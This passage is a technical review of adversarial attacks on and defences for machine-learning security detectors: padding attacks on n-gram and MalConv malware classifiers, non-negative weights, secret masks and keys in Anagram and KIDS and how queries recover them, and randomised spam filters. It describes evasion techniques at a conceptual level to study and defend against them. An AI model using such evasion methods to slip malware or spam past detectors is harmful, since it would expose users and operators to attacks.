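N-grams do not prevent padding either, because the attacker can copy whole n-grams from harmless programs. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on a classifier for Windows programs in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained it on two million files, with the million most frequent byte 6-grams as candidate features. The classifier records only whether each 6-gram occurs in the file. The training method set most of their weights to zero, leaving about 67,000 in use.

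The attacker in this test knew the classifier's weights. Fleshman and colleagues sorted the 6-grams from most to least benign and added them one at a time to an unused section at the end of each malicious file, where they couldn't affect how the program ran. This is the good-word attack on spam filters, with 6-grams in place of words. Every file evaded the classifier once the top 41 n-grams, at most 246 bytes in total, had been added.

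Fleshman and colleagues ran a similar attack on MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The attack calculates which bytes in the added section would lower the network's malware score the most. It succeeded on 95.4% of 1,000 malicious files.

### Weights that cannot be negative

To prevent padding, Fleshman and colleagues trained the n-gram classifier again but did not allow any weight to be negative. The classifier flags a file if

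w · x ≥ |b|

Here x contains a 1 for each n-gram that occurs in the file and a 0 for every other n-gram, w contains the weights, and |b| is the threshold. w · x is therefore the sum of the weights of the n-grams in the file. Appending content to the file can only change 0s in x to 1s. Because no weight is negative, the sum cannot fall, and a flagged file stays flagged however much the attacker appends.

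The constraint is also easy to implement, because the training program only has to reset any negative weight to zero after each step. Benign n-grams still influence the threshold, but they cannot lower a file's score. The guarantee depends on recording either whether an n-gram occurs or its raw count. If the classifier divided the counts by file length, padding would dilute the malicious n-grams, as it does in Anagram.

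Fleshman and colleagues also applied the constraint to MalConv and two spam filters. The table gives each result without the constraint and then with it. Accuracy and recall (the detection rate) were measured on unmodified inputs.

| Classifier | Evasion by padding | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte 6-grams | 100% → 0% | 95.5% → 91.1% | 0.987 → 0.885 |
| MalConv | 95.4% → 0.6% | 94.1% → 89.4% | 0.972 → 0.888 |
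| Spam filter, 2006 data | 100% → 0% | 96.5% → 82.6% | 0.993 → 0.820 |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | 100% → 0% | 99.7% → 93.6% | 0.999 → 0.940 |

The share of malware that the 6-gram classifier misses rises from 1.3% to 11.5%, although its accuracy drops only modestly. The classifier can recognise some malicious files only if it also considers which benign n-grams they contain or lack. Fleshman and colleagues argue that this trade-off is acceptable because, for security products, missing some malware is better than raising false alarms. But the share of alarms that are correct also falls slightly, from 0.926 to 0.915, so the defender misses more malware without getting more reliable alarms.

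They suggest using the ordinary classifier most of the time and switching to the constrained one during an attack. This would avoid most of the constrained classifier's drawbacks, but only if the defender can detect the attack. They propose using the constrained classifier's confidence as the signal, since it was much lower during attacks, but they did not test the combined system.

The 0.6% of files that evaded the constrained version of MalConv did so despite its guarantee because of how the model handles short files. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special value, which training had caused to raise the malware score slightly. Appending bytes replaced some of this filler and so removed evidence that the file was malicious. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues propose preventing the special value from affecting the score.

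N-gram classifiers have the same gap when an attacker inserts items in the middle of a sequence. In the ransomware example, all the weights are positive, but inserting the clock call lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.5 because it breaks two of the weighted n-grams. Fleshman and colleagues expect their defence to work when the attacker inserts bytes between functions. It probably would, because each insertion breaks at most five 6-grams. But the defence offers no guarantee against an attacker who can insert junk throughout the malicious code.

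When each feature is a single call, inserting a call never removes another one. A classifier that records which calls occur and has no negative weights would therefore be immune to insertions anywhere in the sequence, as long as the original calls still occur and the detector still records them. This would make Chen and colleagues' choice much stronger, but the classifier would lose both the order of the calls and any evidence that an app is harmless.

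The constraint also doesn't protect against attackers who remove or rewrite the malicious n-grams. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and restores it only when it runs, is a common way to do this. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing to detectors that observe the program as it runs. They argue that blocking padding is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to use methods that take more effort, and they cite a survey in which nine out of ten studies of evading PDF malware detectors used attacks that only added content.

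### How much evidence an edit destroys

The ransomware example has only six calls, so one insertion can remove most of the evidence. A real program file has far more n-grams. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps an n-gram classifier. They altered malicious files without using the classifier's weights. The classifier used a million 6-gram features and had the same 95.5% accuracy as the one that 41 benign n-grams defeated.

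One test applied up to ten random edits to each of 1,000 malicious files without changing what the programs did. The edits included renaming a section of the file, appending bytes and adding an unused function to the program's imports. Only 3 files evaded the n-gram classifier and 20 evaded MalConv, while between 130 and 783 evaded each of four commercial antivirus products of the time.

In another test, the researchers tried to overwrite the bytes that the n-gram classifier relied on most. They covered each half of a file in turn with other bytes and chose the half whose covering lowered the classifier's confidence more. They repeated this within the chosen half until the region was at most 2,048 bytes, on average less than 0.5% of the file. Replacing this region with random bytes or with bytes from a harmless program had almost no effect on detection, and only 0.13% of files evaded the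 n-gram classifier. The evidence was apparently spread throughout the file, so destroying thousands of neighbouring n-grams still left enough for detection.

In the padding attack, 246 bytes were enough because the attacker knew the classifier's weights and could add exactly the n-grams with large negative weights. Up to 2,048 bytes from a randomly chosen harmless program contain few of those n-grams. Resistance to random benign bytes is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would perform against an adaptive attacker.

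Briguglio and Saad (2020), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis*, also found that the evidence was spread across many n-grams, in a classifier that assigns malware to one of nine families. Deleting one family's nine highest-weighted 6-grams from the feature lists of all 10,896 files caused only 24 more errors, 17 of them among that family's 2,942 files. They edited only the feature lists, so they did not have to keep any malware working. They also warned that an attacker could fool a detector by adding n-grams with large negative weights, and suggested retraining with such n-grams added to malicious samples.

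Fleshman and colleagues also packed the test files with UPX, a common tool that alters the whole file. The n-gram classifier still flagged 95.0% of the malware, but the share of harmless files it wrongly flagged rose from 7.9% to 25.2%. Most of the packed files in its training data were malicious, so it had partly learned to treat packing as evidence of malware.

The other test added malicious behaviour to harmless programs, mostly by chaining together instructions the programs already contained. The n-gram classifier flagged 15.3% of the 13,560 infected files, but it had already flagged nearly all of those before the infection. The added behaviour accounted for only 0.4 percentage points. A new n-gram classifier trained specifically to recognise files altered by the infection tool was 97.6% accurate. The tool therefore left traces in the n-grams, but the original training data had too few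 examples of them for the first classifier to learn.

### When each kind of detector suits the data

A defender might prefer an anomaly detector because clumsy insertions increase its score, but some data makes anomaly detection impractical. Wressnegger, Schwenk and colleagues (2013), in *A Close Look on n-Grams in Intrusion Detection*, proposed three measurements for deciding whether it is likely to work:

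- Perturbation is the share of n-grams in a harmless input that are missing from the training data. If it stays high, harmless inputs look anomalous.
- Density is the number of different n-grams in the data divided by the number of possible ones. If it is high, attacks have few unfamiliar n-grams left to reveal them.
- Variability measures how hard the next item in a sequence is to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random data scores 1 and has no structure to learn.

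Classification requires enough representative examples of both harmless and malicious inputs. Wressnegger and colleagues point out that a defender can collect malicious web pages by visiting many sites automatically, but has to wait for attacks on a server to arrive. Anomaly detection is therefore the natural choice for the server, where good examples of attacks are scarce.

They tested both approaches on three kinds of data: requests to a web server, records of what JavaScript programs did when they ran, and JavaScript code converted into general tokens. For anomaly detection, they used Anagram and a support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around the normal data. For classification, they gave Anagram a second filter trained on attacks and trained the support vector machine to learn a boundary between the two classes. The test data contained different types of attacks from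 the training data. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

| Data | Anagram, anomaly detection | Anagram, classification | Support vector machine, anomaly detection | Support vector machine, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests | 93.0% | 83.8% | 98.2% | 100% |
| JavaScript behaviour | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| JavaScript code | 63.1% | 82.9% | 14.8% | 94.6% |

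The perturbation measurement predicted the failure on JavaScript behaviour. Programmers can freely choose the variable names and strings in the records, so 5–10% of the n-grams in harmless programs were still new after training. Wressnegger and colleagues also warn that an overfull Bloom filter can hide this problem. When their filter was about 80% full, the share of new n-grams seemed to approach zero because the filter mistook new n-grams for stored ones.

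Replacing names and strings with general tokens, as in the JavaScript data, lowers the perturbation. With this change, Anagram detected 63.1% of attacks without any examples of attacks to learn from. Replacing too much raises the density, because harmless and malicious programs start to look the same. Longer n-grams reduce the density but need more training data. Anagram's detection rate on the JavaScript data fell from 63.1% with 4-grams to 15.9% with 7-grams.

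Wressnegger and colleagues did not test altered attacks, so their measurements show only which approach is likely to be more accurate on unaltered ones. When harmless programs constantly produce new n-grams, the n-grams created by an inserted call no longer stand out, so anomaly detection loses both its accuracy and its advantage against clumsy edits. The defender then has to use a classifier trained on malware, but the same inserted call breaks up n-grams that the classifier uses as evidence. Replacing freely chosen names with tokens helps both methods, because an attacker can no longer create or break an n-gram just by renaming a variable.

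## Intrusion detectors with a secret mask or key

Padding works best for an attacker who knows how the detector combines its evidence. Anagram scores a packet by the share of its n-grams that are new. Two groups of researchers tried to withhold part of this knowledge by building a secret into the detector. The secret determines which bytes are scored together in Anagram, and where one feature ends and the next begins in KIDS, a later detector. Both use a fixed secret selection, which the defender makes at random once and applies to every packet.

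### Anagram's mask

The secret in Anagram is a mask, a random string of 0s and 1s, for example 100 positions long. The detector repeats the mask along the whole length of the packet, which splits the packet into two parts, the bytes under a 1 and the bytes under a 0. Anagram scores each part separately and gives the packet the higher score. Wang and colleagues gave each detector its own mask and assumed that an attacker could not learn it without first breaking into the machine.

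Suppose a packet of 200 bytes contains 40 bytes of attack code and 160 bytes of familiar padding. If every n-gram in the code is new, and the n-grams at its edges are ignored, the packet scores 20%. If a mask then splits the packet into two parts of 100 bytes, with 30 bytes of the code in one and 10 in the other, the parts score 30% and 10%, and the packet gets the higher score, 30%. If the mask splits the code evenly, both parts score 20%, and the mask makes no difference.

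The higher of the two parts' scores can't be below their average, so a mask almost never helps a padded attack. But it also raises the scores of harmless packets. One with a single unusual 10-byte word would score 5% without a mask and 10% if the whole word fell into one part. The mask does nothing against an attack made up entirely of familiar n-grams, because each part would look normal too.

Wang and colleagues considered two ways of using a mask. In randomised modelling, the detector trains a separate model for each part of the packet. They tried this with PAYL, and it stopped the mimicry attack but greatly increased the computing resources needed to run the detector. In randomised testing, which they chose for Anagram, the detector trains on whole packets and checks both parts against the same model. This works because Anagram doesn't record where in a packet an n-gram occurred. The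 two parts together contain about as many n-grams as the whole packet, so checking them separately adds hardly any work.

### What the mask cost in accuracy

A completely random mask breaks up most of the sequences that Anagram needs. Five neighbouring bytes stay together only if all five positions in the mask have the same digit, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, so about 94% of the packet's 5-grams would be lost. Completely random masks did perform poorly, so Wang and colleagues required every run of equal digits to be at least ten positions long, which keeps at least six complete 5-grams in each run.

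They also found that the two parts should be roughly equal in size. Splitting the packet 10% to 90% gave a poor false positive rate, probably because a few unusual bytes make up a large share of a small part. In their tests, neither part could be more than twice as large as the other.

With these two rules, they repeated their main test ten times for each n-gram length and set the threshold to catch every attack. The average false positive rates were comparable to those without a mask, especially when Anagram also used its filter of known-bad n-grams, but the rates varied more, particularly for short n-grams.

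To avoid a bad mask, the defender can test several on normal traffic and keep one that works well. This makes the secret a little easier to guess. If only the best tenth of masks are acceptable, and the attacker can work out which ones, the attacker has a tenth as many to consider.

These tests measured the mask's drawbacks but not its benefits. Wang and colleagues reported no test of padded attacks against the masked version of Anagram. Their evidence that a secret split stops mimicry came from PAYL with separate models, a more resource-intensive design.

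### How accuracy limits secrecy

A mask of 100 positions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Swapping all the 0s and 1s produces the same two parts, so there are half as many ways to split a packet. The rule about runs removes almost all of them. Wang and colleagues did not publish a count of the masks that remain, so the figures below are this report's own calculations from their rules.

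Suppose the mask consists of m runs, each at least ten positions long. Removing nine positions from each run leaves 100 − 9m positions, in m runs of at least one position each. There are 99 − 9m gaps between these positions, and the mask changes digit at m − 1 of them. The number of ways to choose those gaps is C(99 − 9m, m − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The total is the sum of these counts for m = 1 to 10.

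| Runs (m) | C(99 − 9m, m − 1) | Ways to cut the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C(90, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | C(81, 1) | 81 |
| 3 | C(72, 2) | 2,556 |
| 4 | C(63, 3) | 39,711 |
| 5 | C(54, 4) | 316,251 |
| 6 | C(45, 5) | 1,221,759 |
| 7 | C(36, 6) | 1,947,792 |
| 8 | C(27, 7) | 888,030 |
| 9 | C(18, 8) | 43,758 |
| 10 | C(9, 9) | 1 |
| Total | | 4,459,940 |

This is slightly more than 2²², so the secret has about 22 bits, compared with 99 for a completely random split. The rule about equal parts removes another 229,190 possibilities and leaves 4,230,750, which is still about 22 bits. Nearly all the loss of bits therefore comes from keeping the n-grams whole.

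A defender could regain some secrecy by splitting packets into more parts. A similar count gives about 142.5 million ways, or about 27 bits, to split a packet into three parts with runs of at least ten. Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, tested masks of 128 to 256 positions that divided each packet into two to seven parts. Every version detected all the attacks with a false positive rate below 1%, but the rate rose with the number of parts.

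A false-alarm rate just below 1% would still be far too high for many sites. On the Columbia server, where a rate of 0.01% meant about one false alarm an hour, 1% would mean about 100. The test also used too few harmless payloads to show whether a masked detector can match the 0.006% rate that Anagram achieved without a mask. With only 1,050 payloads, a single false alarm would give a rate of almost 0.1%.

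Pastrana Portillo also compared scores with and without a two-part mask. The mask raised the scores of both harmless packets and blended attacks, but raised those of harmless packets more. The two groups remained reasonably distinct, though the defender had to set a considerably higher threshold to keep false alarms low.

### KIDS and its secret delimiters

In *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection*, Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) applied a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A stolen key is much easier to replace than a whole algorithm. They argued that intrusion detectors should therefore use a public method with a different secret key at each site.

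Their detector splits payloads into words instead of n-grams. It cuts the payload at certain characters, called delimiters, and the set of delimiters is the key. The detector stores every word that occurs in normal traffic, then scores a new packet by the percentage of its words that are not among the stored words.

For example, if "/" is the only delimiter, the normal address "/staff/list" gives the words "staff" and "list". The address "/exec/staff" then contains one new word out of two and scores 50%. If the delimiters are instead "a" and "i", the normal address gives "/st", "ff/l" and "st". "/exec/staff" gives "/exec/st" and "ff", which are both new, so it scores 100%. Adding "staff" to make the packet look normal would not have helped an attacker in this case.

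The protection is weaker if the attacker copies longer stretches of normal traffic, because any delimiters will cut the copied text in the same places as the original, except perhaps near its ends. The key therefore makes short padding unreliable, but an attacker with enough room can still use long padding without knowing the key.

Mrdovic and Perunicic first chose 20 delimiters that suit web traffic, such as spaces and slashes, and then tried random sets. They trained the detector on web traffic to their department, and the number of stored words grew very little after 96 hours. They tested each version on seven days of normal traffic and on 15 attacks they generated with a public toolkit.

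| Delimiters | Normal words stored | Score of one outlying harmless packet | Lowest score of any attack packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen for web traffic | about 33,000 | 64% | 55% |
| 20 random characters | almost 42,000 | 47% | 55% |
| 15 random characters | almost 50,000 | 51% | 56% |

Most harmless packets scored below 10% with all three sets. With the random keys, the detector had to store roughly 30% and 50% more words, but this had no significant effect on its speed. The random keys also separated the outlying harmless packet from the attacks better than the hand-picked delimiters did.

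These results suggest that accuracy constrains the key much less in this detector than in Anagram. Mrdovic and Perunicic drew their random delimiters from 119 character codes. There are about 2.5 × 10²² ways to choose 20 of them, equivalent to a key of about 74 bits. They published results for only two of the random keys they tried, so it is unclear how many of the others would work as well. They illustrated the protection against mimicry with a single simplified example.

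In *KIDS*, Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) developed the idea into the Keyed Intrusion Detection System. KIDS also uses short sequences of words as features. The method remains public and the set of delimiters secret.

### Keyed learning

Keyed learning, a later proposal, extends the idea to any system that learns from data. The secret key is an additional input to training. It can determine which features the system uses, which examples it learns from, and which learning algorithm it runs and with what settings. In an anomaly detector, the key can also determine when the detector checks for attacks and which data it checks. If these choices need more bits than the key contains, a standard cryptographic function can stretch the key into a longer sequence that looks random.

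A secret mask or key is meant to prevent an attacker from repeating the training and obtaining the same classifier. A long key is not enough, because different keys can produce classifiers that behave almost identically. For example, a key that selects 20 of 40 features has about 138 billion possible values, or 37 bits. But if the features overlap so much that the resulting classifiers agree on 98% of inputs, an attacker can train a copy with any key and predict most of the real classifier's decisions.

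This is especially likely when the system has good features and plenty of training data, because most keys then produce a classifier close to the correct one. A defender can gain secrecy by giving each classifier less information, which makes the classifiers differ more but tends to make them less accurate. Anagram's mask involves the same tradeoff.

### How the secrets leaked

Wang and colleagues had assumed that the mask would stay secret until someone broke into the machine, but *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) showed that an attacker can recover it by sending chosen inputs to the detector for a short time and observing its answers. Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) similarly found that an attacker could recover the key of KIDS with a small number of queries.

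According to *Randomized anagram revisited*, an attacker who knows the mask can evade Anagram more easily than if Anagram used no mask. One likely reason is the higher threshold that Pastrana Portillo measured. The defender accepts higher scores as normal in order to keep the attacker uncertain, so an attacker who knows the mask faces only a more lenient threshold. *Randomized anagram revisited* also proposes a simple countermeasure to the attack.

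The number of possible keys is a poor measure of the security of KIDS. An attacker would have no realistic chance of guessing one of 2.5 × 10²² keys at random, but one who can query the detector can rule out many keys with each answer. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so identifying one of Anagram's 4,459,940 splits with certainty takes at least 23 answers, and identifying one of these KIDS keys takes at least 75. Real attacks may need many more, but adding one bit to the key, which doubles the number of possible keys, may add only one query to the attack.

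Ciphers also use fixed keys, and attackers can often see much of their output. They stay secure because cryptographers design them so that the output reveals nothing useful about the key. A detector can't work like that, because its answer has to depend consistently on the packet's content. If the secret affects which packets raise an alarm, the alarms contain information about the secret.

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a secret key that reorders and rescales the channels of a neural network, so that attackers have more trouble finding the parameters worth tampering with. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but the paper claims only that the key makes an attack harder, because statistics about the channels may still reveal roughly which ones belong together.

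### Protecting a fixed secret

The most direct protection is to hide the detector's decisions from the attacker. A detector that only sends alarms to its operators reveals much less than one that visibly blocks packets. However, detectors are often installed to block traffic, and hiding their decisions can be difficult. The shadow server that Wang and colleagues proposed answers flagged requests more slowly than ordinary ones, so an attacker could tell from the delay which requests Anagram flagged. Slowing every request equally would hide this but lose most of the benefit of sending only some requests to the slower server.

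Defenders can also limit how many queries an attacker gets. Probing a detector tends to trigger alarms, and a sudden burst would stand out on a server that normally produces about one false alarm an hour. Operators can then block the sender or investigate. A patient attacker can avoid this by spreading the queries over weeks or using many computers, as long as the secret stays the same.

Changing the secret makes the attacker start again. As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs 500 queries to recover the secret and can send 20 a day without being noticed. The attack would take 25 days, so a defender who changes the secret every week limits the attacker to 140 queries against each one. But even part of a secret can be useful to an attacker, so the defender should change it well before the attacker could recover all of it.

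How often a defender can change the secret mask or key depends on the design. Anagram can switch to a new mask immediately because its model of normal traffic stays the same, though the threshold may need adjusting because false positive rates vary between masks. A new KIDS key changes the words, so the defender must retrain the detector on either the original traffic, if it was kept, or several more days of new traffic. Wang and colleagues considered keeping training data impractical for a detector in real use. A KIDS operator could instead train models for several keys at once and switch between them, but would have to store perhaps 50,000 words for each key.

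At the extreme, a detector selects new features at random for every query. This leaves no fixed choice for an attacker to recover, but the attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the answers. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a way to distort a classifier's outputs so that others can't use them to train a copy. To prevent averaging, the method gives the same distorted answer each time a query is repeated.

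## Spam filters that use random subsets of features

A fixed mask or key gives an attacker one secret to recover. A spam filter can avoid this by switching at random between classifiers that use different features, so a spammer who prepares a message for one classifier may face another. Random subsets can also help during training, because a classifier trained without the most obvious words has to learn from others. Many tests combine the two methods, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the spammer's uncertainty.

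### A game with two classifiers

Suppose a spam filter has two classifiers. Classifier A looks at the words in a message and detects 96% of spam. Classifier B looks at the links and the sender's details and detects 88%. A spammer can neutralise either set of features, which cuts the detection rate of the classifier that uses it to 0%, but doesn't have the resources to neutralise both. (The numbers are invented.)

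A filter that always uses A detects nothing once the spammer neutralises A. Suppose the filter instead uses A with probability p and B otherwise, and draws again for each message. It then detects 88(1 − p)% of spam if the spammer neutralises A, and 96p% if the spammer neutralises B. The spammer will choose whichever is lower, so the defender does best by making them equal:

96p = 88(1 − p), so p = 88/184 = 0.478

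| Filter | Spammer neutralises A | Spammer neutralises B | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| Always B | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| A with probability 0.478, otherwise B | 45.9% | 45.9% | 91.8% |
| Flag if either A or B flags | 88% | 96% | 96–100% |

The filter uses its better classifier slightly less than half the time, because the spammer gains more by neutralising that one. The spammer's best strategy is to neutralise A with probability 96/184, or 0.522. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

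Choosing between two classifiers at random guarantees a spam detection rate of 45.9%, while a single classifier guarantees nothing. Flagging a message whenever either classifier flags it guarantees 88%. With the same two classifiers, random choice can never detect more spam than this combined rule, because a message that passes the rule has passed both classifiers and would pass whichever one was selected.

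The combined rule can raise more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail, random choice also flags 1%, while the combined rule flags up to 2%, depending on how often the two make the same mistakes. The defender could adjust both classifiers so that each flags only 0.5% of legitimate mail, which would keep the total within 1%. This would lower the detection rate, but random choice would be better only if the combined rule's guaranteed detection rate fell from 88% to below 45.9%.

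A fair test of random choice therefore has to compare it with a filter that uses both sets of features at the same false positive rate. Random choice may still be worthwhile if running both classifiers on every message takes too much computation, though it remains weak against repeated attempts.

### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analysed how often a defender should use each of two classifiers. They first considered an attacker who trains a copy of the filter on its decisions. They proved that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from examples, the attacker can efficiently learn an accurate copy from the classifier's decisions.

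Switching between two classifiers makes the copy less accurate. If they disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the filter uses the first with probability p, the best single copy is wrong on a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

If the classifiers disagree on 10% of messages and the filter uses them equally often, an attacker's copy of the filter is wrong 5% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li tested this on emails from the energy company Enron by splitting the features into two non-overlapping subsets and training a classifier on each. Random switching made the filter harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as they used more training data, probably because the two classifiers became more alike.

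In their model of a targeted attack, the attacker finds an input that gets past one of the classifiers. The other classifier also misses it with probability 1 − Δ. An attack on the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ

The attacker will target whichever classifier the filter uses more often, so the best defence is to use them equally. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often, since at least one must be wrong whenever they do. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that more accurate classifiers can leave the defender worse off after a targeted attack, although they don't recommend using inaccurate ones.

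This result is much bleaker than the 45.9% in the two-classifier game. In that game, A misses 4% of spam and B misses 12%, so they disagree on at most 16% of it. With Δ = 0.16, Vorobeychik and Li's formula gives a detection rate of 8%. The difference comes from the formula's assumption that disagreement on ordinary inputs also shows how often one classifier catches an attack designed for the other. Two classifiers can agree on nearly all ordinary spam and still be evaded by different attacks if one uses words and the other uses links. Classifiers that use random subsets of the same words probably fall somewhere in between, because pasting in a paragraph of ordinary text would affect both.

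Vorobeychik and Li reached almost the opposite conclusion about indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs at once and aren't tailored to a particular classifier. In the simplest version of their model, an attack spoils the same share of inputs whichever classifier the filter uses. Switching to a less accurate classifier then only adds errors, so the defender should nearly always use the more accurate one. The main exception is when the more accurate classifier is considerably easier to attack.

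They place spam closer to the indiscriminate type, and spear phishing, which sends deceptive messages to chosen victims, closer to the targeted type. But spammers who send messages in bulk can still tailor them to the classifier by first testing thousands of words against it, as in Lowd and Meek's attack.

A filter with one classifier can also vary its threshold at random. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) analysed this as a game, using sample data from a network intrusion detector. In the analysis, random thresholds forced a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowered the detector's expected losses from missed attacks and false alarms.

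### Alternating between two feature subsets

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) tested random switching on spam in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, a wider study of how to predict human behaviour. They used 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and compressed about 250,000 word features into 20 numerical features, each a weighted combination of many words. One filter used all 20 features. The other switched at random between two classifiers, each trained on ten features chosen at random.

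| Filter | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two random subsets of ten | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Random switching lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in normal use and raised it by 20.7 points under attack, so the switching filter would be more accurate overall if attacks took place more than about 10% of the time. Under attack, the ordinary filter was not much more accurate than random guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time because half the messages were legitimate.

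The researchers calculated a separate attack for each filter, and accounted for both classifiers when attacking the switching filter. This is a stronger test than reusing an attack designed for the ordinary filter. However, each attack was a shift in the 20 compressed features, and Colbaugh and colleagues didn't turn these shifts into actual messages. A spammer changes words, and each word can affect several compressed features at once.

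Colbaugh and colleagues also didn't test a filter that runs both classifiers on every message. The gain could have come from the attacker's uncertainty about which classifier would be used, or from training on smaller subsets, which stops a classifier from relying on the same few features. Two random sets of ten features out of 20 share five on average, so the attacker could affect both classifiers by changing the shared ones. The researchers described the experiment as preliminary.

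### Spreading the weight over more words

The random subspace method, which trains each classifier on its own random subset of the features, can strengthen a filter even if the finished filter is deterministic. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score at least 1.5. Trained on all its features, it gives "pills" a weight of 3.0, and "pharmacy" and "prescription" 0.5 each. A message with all three words scores 4.0. If the spammer removes "pills", the score falls to 1.0 and the message passes.

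Now suppose the defender trains three classifiers, each on two of the words, and averages their weights. (These weights are also invented.)

| Words available in training | "pills" | "pharmacy" | "prescription" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills", "pharmacy" | 3.0 | 1.0 | – |
| "pills", "prescription" | 3.0 | – | 1.0 |
| "pharmacy", "prescription" | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average (missing words count as 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

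The full message still scores 4.0, but without "pills" it now scores 2.0, so the filter blocks it. The spammer has to remove two words to get through. The averaged filter is harder to evade because it relies less on any one word, even though it gives the same answer every time and the spammer may know all its weights.

In *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) tested whether the random subspace method has this effect on real spam filters. They used several types of linear classifier, which add up weighted features, and also tested bagging, which trains each classifier on a random sample of the messages instead of the features. In a companion paper, *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments* (2010), they said their results gave some hints that combining classifiers can be useful against attackers. Two years earlier,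 in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, the same researchers had proposed combining classifiers for a different reason, to hide information about the filter by making its decisions partly random.

Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) returned to randomization in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, which models spam filtering as a game. The defender chooses a probability distribution over the filter's weights, and the attacker chooses one over possible changes to the messages. The defender wants to avoid errors, while the attacker wants spam to pass but is penalized for changing it. Training searches for a Nash equilibrium between the two distributions.

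They tested the resulting filter on a public collection of emails from 2007, using the presence or absence of 1,000 words as features. The simulated attacker knew the filter exactly and changed the words with the largest weights first. Without an attack, this filter, an ordinary support vector machine and two other secure classifiers had similarly high detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. Under attack, only the filter from the randomised game and one of the other secure classifiers, InvarSVM, had higher detection rates than the ordinary support vector machine. InvarSVM involves no randomness and is trained against the worst changes that an attacker could make to a limited number of features.

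Rota Bulò and colleagues explain that both filters had more uniform weights, so the attacker had to change more words. The attacker in the test knew the filter exactly, so uncertainty about it can't explain the result. Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how the improvement relates to the use of probability distributions. They also warn that training against a simulated attacker can increase false alarms, because the filter learns to treat a narrower range of messages as legitimate.

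### Randomness in both training and use

Yang and Chen applied randomness at both stages. An ordinary random forest had used a few of the 57 features in their spam data in most of its trees, so they changed the training method to make it use features more evenly. They first trained an ordinary forest and measured how vulnerable each feature made it. At each branching point, they calculated

|spam share on one side − spam share on the other side| × share of training messages that reach this point

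For example, if half of the training messages reach a test on dollar signs, and the two sides contain 90% and 10% spam, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A high value means that a spammer can change many decisions by altering this feature. Yang and Chen took the highest value for each feature in each tree, averaged these values over the trees to get a vulnerability d, and then trained a new forest in which each feature's usefulness is multiplied by

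w = e^(−rd/c)

The value c is how hard the feature is for the spammer to change, and r controls how strongly the forest avoids vulnerable features. With r = 1.5, c = 1 and d = 0.4, the weight is 0.55, so to be chosen, the feature has to be nearly twice as useful as one with no vulnerability. Raising r helped up to a point, but when it was too high, the forest relied heavily on other features, which then became vulnerable.

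They then sorted the trees into ten groups, so that trees in different groups shared few features. For each message, the filter picks five trees at random from every group, 50 in total. This is much less risky than choosing one of two classifiers.

The simulated spammer first replaced features in 50 spam messages with their average values in legitimate mail to learn which changes most often got a message through. The spammer then made these changes in the same order to every new message. When the spammer changed four features, 64% of spam evaded the ordinary forest and 35% evaded the new filter. With no limit on changes, the spammer had to change an average of 4.1 features to evade the ordinary forest and 8.9 to evade the new filter.

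Both stages seem to have contributed on the spam data. The forest with weighted training but no random selection of trees was usually the second hardest to evade, behind the full method. A filter that averaged models trained on random subspaces came next in the average number of features the spammer had to change, which fits the idea that spreading the weight helps. But on a network data set with only 14 features, selecting trees at random made little difference to that average, perhaps because so many trees had to share the same features.

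The detection rate on unmodified spam stayed close to that of the ordinary forest. Yang and Chen reported only that the false positive rates were below 10%, so it is unclear whether the more robust filter also blocked more legitimate mail. Their attacker changed features in a fixed order learned in advance, and might have done better by adapting the changes to each message.

### Replacing words with synonyms

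A classifier trained on a small subset of words ignores all the others, so a spammer can replace a word it treats as a sign of spam with an ignored one that means the same thing. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied spammers who replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose. A spammer can write "cash" for "money", replace the letter "o" with a zero or misspell "clearance" as "claerance".

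Earlier models often measured the spammer's cost by adding up the changes to all the features:

cost = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

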